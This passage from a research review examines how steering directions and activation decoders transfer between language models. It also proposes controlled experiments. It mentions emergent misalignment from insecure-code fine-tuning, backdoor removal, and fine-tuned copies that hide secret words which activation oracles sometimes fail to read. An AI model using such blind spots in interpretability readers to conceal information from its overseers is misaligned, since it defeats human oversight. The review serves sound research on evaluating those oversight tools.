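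Coverage may also explain an earlier failure. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred directions for steering a model's language from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B. The smaller model's own directions had 31% accuracy for Bulgarian and 42% for Czech, while the transferred directions had 1% and 2%. Transfer worked better for languages more common in a sample of web text. Poor coverage would produce this pattern if the map's training text had a similar mix of languages.

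### Random directions that worked about as well

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got a much less favourable result. Syed fine-tuned four small models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. This kind of training can cause bad behaviour on unrelated prompts. Syed measured that behaviour by counting how many replies to 115 prompts contained code that didn't belong there.

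The direction was the average last-layer activation of the fine-tuned model minus that of the original. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of affected replies by 21 to 51. Directions mapped from another model family by ridge regression reduced it by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 pairs, and by at most one in the other six. But in all six successful pairs, a random direction of the same length produced at least half the reduction. Syed concludes that the mapped directions probably disturb the receiving model in a general way instead of acting specifically on the misalignment.

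In Syed's study, random directions matched in length to Llama's own direction changed at most two replies, while those matched in length to the direction carried from Qwen into Llama removed at least 23. The model and layer were the same, so length is the most likely explanation. Syed's method, as described, doesn't rescale the carried direction to the length of the native one. If the map produced a very long vector, the matching random vector would be just as long, and a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this by applying every direction at the same strength as the native one.

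Syed changed the activation at the last layer, at the final prompt token, which could add to the problem. Only the unembedding step follows that layer, so the change can directly affect only the first token of the reply. A random push might prevent the model from starting with code just by changing the first word.

The controls were also noisy. For the pair from Gemma to Qwen, a random direction failed Syed's test, but a random direction made exactly perpendicular to the real one passed. These two controls are practically the same, because almost any random direction in a space with over a thousand dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the real one. The different outcomes therefore suggest that the result varies from one random draw to another. Syed reports only whether each control reached half the real effect, not how large each control's effect was.

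The activations Syed used to fit the maps may also have varied too little. They came from the same 115 prompts, so they can vary along at most a few hundred of the model's dimensions. It's also unclear from the description whether they came from both the original and the fine-tuned models. If they came only from the originals, they may have varied very little along the shift that fine-tuning caused. This could explain why a carried direction was hardly better than a random one, but not why the random ones worked.

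### Small models, weak effects and better controls

Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, had already transferred directions between models of up to 3 billion parameters. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the directions controlled refusal and the removal of backdoors (behaviours set off by a hidden trigger). The maps between models were linear maps and autoencoders trained on each task's own data, so coverage should have been high. The coverage account therefore predicts the positive results, but they don't show that a map fitted on ordinary text would have worked.

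According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) found in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* that steering transferred for most concepts in larger models but deteriorated below about 1.7 billion parameters. In Armstrong and colleagues' own study, the two smallest receiving models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of native refusal when the map had the extra prompts. The two studies differ in concepts, maps and measures, so size alone is unlikely to limit transfer.

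Agarwal's main figures also show how a ratio can mislead. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that, over 20 ordered pairs of five models, the success rate was 71.0% with carried directions, 68.0% with native ones and 65.7% at baseline. If that baseline means no intervention, the recovery formula gives 5.3/2.3, or 230%. This overstates the advantage of the carried directions, because the native ones barely improved on the baseline and the difference between carried and native was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Ratios of this kind are unstable when a small model's own direction has little effect. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, six of the eight weakest refusal runs with 32 extra prompts had the smallest Llama as the receiving model, and that model's own direction was one of the two weakest.

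*VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models by editing written explanations of their activations, gives a clearer positive result. The researchers used maps to convert a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter model for use in three larger models, to make them reason more briefly. The converted direction shortened their output by 30% to 35%, while random directions sent through the same maps lengthened it by 3.5% to 7.2%. The random directions are a good control because any distortion from the maps affects them too.

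The direction carried over from the small model saved more than a difference of means that the researchers built in each larger model. This seems to be because the edited explanations supplied a better direction to begin with, rather than because the transfer improved it. A difference of means carried from the small model to the 8-billion-parameter one saved 22.0%, compared with 31.9% for the direction from the edited explanations. The larger models answered at least 97.8% of the test questions correctly before steering, so the test was too easy to show whether shorter reasoning would hurt their performance on harder problems.

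In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) transfer a whole labelled dictionary of concepts between models instead of one direction. Their dictionary, the atlas, consists of sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, each with a short description. They run Gemma and another model, such as Llama, on 500,000 passages of varied text, keep each feature's strongest activation in each passage, and fit a map between the two sets of values. They recommend a map limited to rotations and reflections. To find where Llama represents chess, they take the atlas feature for chess, convert it with the map, and look for the parts of Llama that match it best.

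The best matches for chess responded to annotated games and to a description of a chess program. For dreams, one match responded to a passage about waking as a plane landed, which is related but much broader. Adding converted concepts to Llama's activations also shifted its writing toward those concepts. These examples show that a map can preserve broad subjects, but they give little evidence of how often it fails. To improve coverage, Armstrong and colleagues add a few prompts where a tool operates. This method instead uses half a million varied passages, which should cover most common concepts without anyone choosing them but could still miss a rare one.

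### Decodable information and information the model uses

A probe can transfer between models even if neither model uses the information it detects. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%), although it had an advantage in 78 of 91 pairs of models.

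They then removed the directions that the probe relied on from a model's activations and counted how many answers changed. On the five questions that all 14 models had answered correctly, 1.5% of answers changed. Because five questions is so few, they repeated the test on 224 questions that at least ten models had answered correctly, and 5.5% of answers changed. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but mostly don't use it to choose an answer.

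However, the removal test may have targeted the wrong directions. A direction that indicates whether the model will be right might reflect how familiar or difficult the question is. Removing it needn't change the answer, which could depend on other directions that the models also share. Usama and Chang also point out that removing a linear set of directions would miss information stored in a nonlinear form.

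Armstrong and colleagues' refusal test is causal, because the carried direction changes what the receiving model does. They used their correctness and sentiment tools only to read activations, not to steer. The 88% recovery on ARC therefore shows that the receiving model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones in a way that corresponds to the source model's, but not that the model relies on that distinction when it answers.

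Even within one model, the best direction for detecting something may not be the best for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for separating questions that a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong or declines to answer. The best directions for steering were closer to the plain difference of means than the best directions for probing were. A researcher who tests only the best probe direction in another model and finds that it doesn't steer may therefore have chosen the wrong direction to test.

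Decoded text has the same limitation as a probe. If a reading model decodes an activation as being about Diana, the information was available to the reading model, but the source model may not have used it.

### Whether coverage could explain failed reading

Poor coverage might also explain why reading across model families has worked poorly. Nobody has tested this directly, but measurements of whole activations make it plausible. Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on questions from one of nine domains and used them to predict the receiving model's entire activation. Halfway through the network, these maps explained 48% of the variance on new questions from their own domain. On the other eight domains, their $R^2$ averaged −1.94, much worse than guessing each domain's average activation. A map fitted on all nine domains explained 47% of the variance, and one fitted on eight had an $R^2$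 of −0.62 on the ninth.

If a map's training data had poor coverage, the reading model may therefore be describing an activation that is far from the right one. Poor coverage could also explain why Qwen had trouble with full activations after training only on sparse autoencoder features.

Mapping one direction between models is much easier than mapping individual activations, partly because the direction is computed from averages. If a map explains 47% of the variance, its typical error on a single activation is $\sqrt{0.53}$, or about 0.73, of that activation's usual distance from the mean. If the errors are independent, averaging 128 activations divides this by $\sqrt{128}$, to about 0.06. A refusal direction benefits from this averaging in both groups of prompts, but decoding text from one activation does not. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the prompts share, so coverage still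 matters for a single direction.

The direction also has to preserve only one distinction, and the test measures only whether the model refuses. Suppose instead that a text describes a country's fifty-cent coin and a reader has to name that country's currency. The reader needs to recover that the text is about a coin and that the country is New Zealand, not Australia. Each of these details may lie in a different direction, and the map's data would have to vary along all of them. A map that preserves refusal perfectly could therefore still lose the information about which country the text describes.

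But better coverage might not be enough, because even the map fitted on all nine domains left about half of the variance on those domains unexplained. A nonlinear map improved $R^2$ by only about 0.05. Some of what the receiving model represents may have no counterpart in the source model's activation at that layer. Variance is also a poor guide to meaning, since a name might account for very little of it and punctuation or prompt length for a large share.

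A direct test could use a Ministral reader trained on Ministral's own activations. Researchers would leave the reader unchanged and give it Llama's activations through several linear maps, some fitted on general text alone and others on general text plus fragments, absent from the test, about coins, athletes and stars. They could compute $c$ for each test activation with its difference from the average in place of $\delta$. If accuracy rose with coverage and approached the reader's score on Ministral's own activations, the earlier failures would be largely due to the data used to fit the map. If accuracy stayed low even at high coverage, the cause would have to be something a linear map can't transfer.

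## How to test whether a decoding result transfers

The proposed test with Ministral covers one pair of models and one possible cause of failure. A broader design could show how much the source model, the reading model and the map between them each contribute to a decoding result.

A researcher who wants to show that a result on Llama also holds for Qwen first has to say which kind of transfer she means. She could mean that the same procedure works on both models, that Qwen can decode Llama's activations, or that a direction found in Llama also works in Qwen. She should also write down which result would count against the claim. Decoding one model's activations with another takes the most controls, because the decoding model can produce a convincing answer without using those activations.

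### Every source model with every reading model

Let $y_{ij}$ be the score when model $j$ reads model $i$'s activations. It has four parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + m_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is how easy model $i$'s activations are to read, $r_j$ is how well model $j$ reads in general, and $m_{ij}$ covers anything specific to the combination of $i$ and $j$, such as shared coordinates or shared knowledge. A researcher can separate these terms by having every model read all the others' activations as well as its own, but not from self-reading alone.

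*Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports three of the four combinations of reader and source model for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B in its main comparison. Llama had a ROUGE-L score of 0.286 on its own activations, while Qwen scored 0.254 on its own and 0.274 on Llama's. Llama's activations were apparently easier to read, which would explain 0.020 of the 0.032 gap between the two models' scores on their own activations. The other 0.012 could reflect Llama's ability as a reader or its match with its own activations, and distinguishing these would require Llama's score on Qwen's activations. All these differences are small enough to be mostly noise.

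Training an activation oracle on a model closer to the one it will read can make its readings less accurate. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to play the taboo game with five different secret words, and trained activation oracles on the copies. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named a copy's secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret word.

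The failure was specific to the word each oracle was trained on. When a copy had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. An oracle may learn to ignore a word that is present in every training activation because that word never helps it answer a question. If each oracle had read only the copy it was trained on, the researchers might have concluded that the activations contained little trace of the secret.

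### Facts on which the models differ

To tell which model supplied an answer, Millicent Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that the two models answer differently, then checking whether the reading model changes its answer when given the source model's activation. The differences could come from fine-tuning or different training cut-off dates. Fine-tuning gives more control, since two models with different cut-off dates usually differ in many other ways.

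Suppose researchers teach source model A that a woman called Ines Halvard plays curling, and teach reading model B that she does judo. They then ask B many times which sport she plays, giving it either her name as text or A's activation from a prompt that contains her name.

| What B receives | Says curling | Says judo | Says something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name as text | 5% | 60% | 35% |
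| A's activation | 30% | 45% | 25% |

Patching in the activation makes B state the fact that only A learned 25 percentage points more often. The answer "judo" becomes 15 points less common, and the other answers together become 10 points less common. If the activation had merely disrupted B, those other answers should have become more common, so what A learned probably affected the text.

B still gives its own fact more often than A's, 45% of the time compared with 30%. Repeated sampling would make this worse. If someone drew ten answers and kept only an answer that B gave at least eight times, as in the consensus method described earlier, she would end up with judo about 17 times as often as curling.

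A real test would need many people like Ines. For half of them, model A should learn curling and model B judo, and for the other half the reverse, so that a general preference for one word cancels out. Both words should already have appeared in both models' training data, because a reader may be unable to name something it has never encountered. The researchers also need to check that each model gives the fact it was taught when asked directly.

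### Controls for the activation

Each control changes what B receives and leaves the question the same.

| What B receives | Other explanation it tests | Result that would weaken the case for A's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The name as text, with no activation | B would say curling anyway | Curling near 30% |
| Neither the name nor an activation | B says curling when it has nothing to go on | Curling near 30% |
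| A's activation from a prompt about someone else | A's training shifted all its activations toward curling | Curling well above 5% |
| A random vector of equal length | Any disturbance makes B say curling more often | Curling well above 5% |
| A random vector sent through the map | The map produces vectors that B reads as curling | Curling well above 5% |

Suppose B outputs "curling" 20% of the time when it receives A's activation for a person who rows. Then 15 of the 25 percentage points reflect something common to A's activations, and only 10 are specific to Ines. If B outputs "curling" 30% of the time with no name and no activation, the activation may not have conveyed who Ines is, leaving B with its default answers.

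The random vectors must have the right length. Karvonen and colleagues rescale every vector before their oracle receives it, but in an ordinary Patchscope the researcher has to match the length. A map also adds a constant, which doesn't cancel when the map converts a whole activation, so even a random vector may end up close to B's average activation, and B could write something plausible about it. To make the control fair, the researcher should draw random vectors around A's average activation, at about the same distance from it as real activations.

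If the reader receives several activations, a researcher can replace them one at a time. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of familiar words that a prompt redefines, patched activations at three positions. One control replaced only the activation at the definition with one from a different item, and another replaced all three. In the example, the researcher could replace only the activation at Ines's surname and keep those for the rest of the prompt.

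Trained readers need a further control, because training teaches them which answers are common. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trained one version of its reader on activations paired with the wrong texts, and also tested the trained reader without an activation. Without an activation, the trained reader still did much better than an untrained one on classification questions, but remained weak on facts and summaries. Much of a good classification score may therefore come from the reader's training.

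The source model can also serve as a control. If B says curling 5% of the time when it receives the activation for Ines's name from a copy of A that never learned about her, the other 25 points depend on what A learned. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies similar reasoning to autoencoders trained on four base models. When used unchanged on copies of those models that hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", the autoencoders produced descriptions that named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The same text gave a different word for each copy, which text inversion can't explain.

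*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes stricter comparisons, such as with models that have random weights or are only partly trained. A random network's activations still depend on the input, so a reader trained on them might learn to recover the text. If that reader answered the questions as well as one trained on the real model's activations, then answering them would not require anything the real model had learned.

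### Decisions to make before the test

Researchers should fix the layers, prompts and scoring rule before they look at the test data. They should also try the same number of settings for every pair, to avoid the kind of advantage the any-layer rule gives deeper models.

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) test a method that ranks possible phrases, such as "black hole", by how well they match an activation. The method succeeds if the right phrase is among the top ten at any layer in a middle band of the network. Because this rule is generous, they fixed the band for each of five models before the test and calculated how often a random ranking would succeed under the same rule.

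The scoring rule can hide a real effect. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activation contains. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance. But its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.83, where chance is 0.5. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score for "yes" than a randomly chosen "no" case. So the oracle's scores distinguished the cases, but its threshold for answering "yes" was badly set. Ines would do better to record the probability B gives to "curling" and "judo" than to check only which word it writes.

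After starting their test, Armstrong and colleagues found that removing Gemma 2 27B's own refusal direction made all its replies repetitive, so that direction was a poor standard for judging carried directions. They excluded the model from that test but reported results both ways: recovery with the extra prompts was 82% without Gemma 27B and 75% with it.

### Changing the activation

The controls so far show whether B can decode A's fact from the activation. To learn whether A uses the information B decodes, researchers have to change the activation and check whether B's text and A's behaviour change together.

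Researchers could average model A's activations for people who row, subtract the average for people who play curling, and add the difference to A's activation for Ines, a curler. If model B's decoded text then mentions rowing, and A also answers questions about Ines's equipment with oars instead of brooms, both models respond to the same part of the activation. If only B's text changes, B can decode the information, but A may not rely on it at that layer. If only A's answers change, B fails to decode something that A uses. Replacing the whole activation with one for a rower would be less informative, because it would change the person as well as the sport.

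Gong and colleagues tested this for their phrases by replacing the representation of one concept with that of another. The models' answers shifted toward those that fit the replacement. Syed's results suggest that any such test should include a random change of the same size and several strengths of the real change.

### Intervals for pairs of models

Eleven models give $11 \times 10 = 110$ ordered pairs, but the pairs are far from independent because each model appears in 20 of them. If one model is hard to steer, all ten pairs in which it receives a direction do badly. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, when the map was based on ordinary questions alone, average refusal recovery ranged from 12% to 81% across receiving models and from 28% to 69% across source models.

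Suppose each pair's result is an average plus an effect of the source model, an effect of the receiving model and some remaining noise, and that the three vary independently with the same variance $v$. The variance of the average over all pairs is then

$$\frac{v}{11} + \frac{v}{11} + \frac{v}{110} = \frac{21v}{110}$$

Treating the 110 pairs as independent would give a variance of $3v/110$. The true variance is seven times as large, so the interval should be about $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$ times as wide.

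Resampling models instead of pairs gives a suitable interval. A computer draws 11 models at random from the original 11, allowing repeats. It then averages over the pairs, weighting each pair by the number of times it drew one model multiplied by the number of times it drew the other. If it draws Llama 8B three times and Phi twice, the pair from Llama to Phi counts six times. If it never draws Mistral, all of Mistral's pairs drop out. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

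Armstrong and colleagues report that resampling models instead of pairs made their intervals two to three times wider. Refusal recovery was 54%, with an interval of 47% to 59% when they resampled pairs and 37% to 70% when they resampled models. ARC recovery was 16%, with an interval of 2% to 30% when they resampled pairs and −23% to 46% when they resampled models. Because the wider ARC interval includes zero, it leaves open whether any of the effect transferred, though resampling pairs would have suggested that some did.

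Even the wider intervals may be too narrow, because the 11 models come from five families and models in the same family may resemble each other. A study of two models can resample people or questions, but the resulting interval applies only to those two models. The spreads in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*'s main results likewise describe variation between test examples, not between models.

### What a failure can mean

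If B never outputs "curling", there may have been too few trials. With no successes in 40 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. If the failure persists in a larger test, A's activation may not contain the fact, the map may not preserve it, or B may be unable to output it.

The crossed design helps to distinguish these causes. If A can decode the fact from its own activation and B can decode facts from its own activations, B's failure on A's activation is most likely due to the map, whose coverage is worth checking. If B also fails on its own activations, its failure on A's is not evidence against the map.

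If neither model can report the fact from A's activation, a probe may still find it. The probe should learn from some people and predict the sports of others, because otherwise it may learn to recognise something other than the sport. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified the secret word almost perfectly, even from replies to unrelated requests. But each fine-tuned copy of the model supplied both training and test examples, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have recognised the copy rather than the word.

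Their oracles are nonetheless a clear case of a weak reader. The oracle trained on the original Qwen could usually name the word from the same activations, so the activations contained the necessary information. A probe could also recover the word from inside the failing oracles with accuracy well above the 20% expected by chance. The failure therefore occurred between that internal representation and the output. Removing the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of the oracles restored some of the word's probability.

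Gong and colleagues also located a failure in their method by removing one step. The method first proposes phrases and then scores them. With one version, the full method ranked the right phrase in the top ten for 23% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model. When the researchers added the right phrase to the list themselves, the rate was 80% to 99%. Most failures occurred because the method had never proposed the right phrase.

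An intervention can fail for several reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a patched value may not fit the new context, that several redundant parts of a network may do the same job, and that a behaviour may depend on many activations together. The intervention may also be too weak to have a detectable effect. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic groups, patching one to three attention heads changed nothing, but even at best this could have affected less than 2% of the model's prediction error. When the researchers patched all 32 heads of the layer together, predictions for groups defined by age and political party moved in the right direction in 59% of trials.

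An intervention is therefore worth testing within one model before it is tried across two. When Armstrong and colleagues added Qwen 2.5 72B's own refusal direction halfway through the network, it caused no refusals, but adding it three quarters of the way through made the model refuse every harmless prompt. If they had tested only directions carried over from another model, and only at the halfway point, they could have concluded that the directions didn't transfer when the problem was the choice of layer.

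### Separating architecture, data and seed

Armstrong and colleagues' results show that comparing model families can be inconclusive. When their map used only ordinary questions, ARC recovery averaged 45% within families (interval −14% to 74%) and 11% across them (−31% to 43%), but the intervals overlap heavily.

Comparing the matched Mamba and Pythia models described earlier would come close to isolating the effect of architecture. Researchers could isolate the effect of data by training the same architecture on different text. Both comparisons need several random seeds per version.

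Testing whether a model can decode activations from a copy that differs only in its training seed would be especially informative, because even these two models may need a map between their activations. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions from its own activations, 35% from the copy's, and 30% from those of a model with a different architecture trained on the same text. Changing only the seed would then lower accuracy by 25 points, compared with 30 when the architecture also changes.

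### What published tests include

Several recent studies include parts of this design. Bauer and colleagues released their activation oracle tests as a public benchmark, AObench, and repeated their main comparisons with three training seeds. But the oracles they describe are built on Qwen, so the scores don't show how results depend on the model family. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* has unusually thorough controls for the activation and covers several source families, but its questions are about the source text, not facts on which the models disagree.

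Bersia and Gaintseva tested combinations of source and reader models with different secrets, but all the models were copies of one base model. Armstrong and colleagues sent random directions through the map and also resampled the models, but they transferred directions and a probe, not text. Gong and colleagues tested interventions in five models, but each model read only its own activations.

None of these studies trains different model families on conflicting facts and then has them read each other's activations, and none combines this comparison with random vectors sent through the map and intervals computed by resampling models. The curling and judo test could start with copies of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each trained to associate the same people with a different sport. That would give nine source-reader pairs, six of which would need a map or an adapter.
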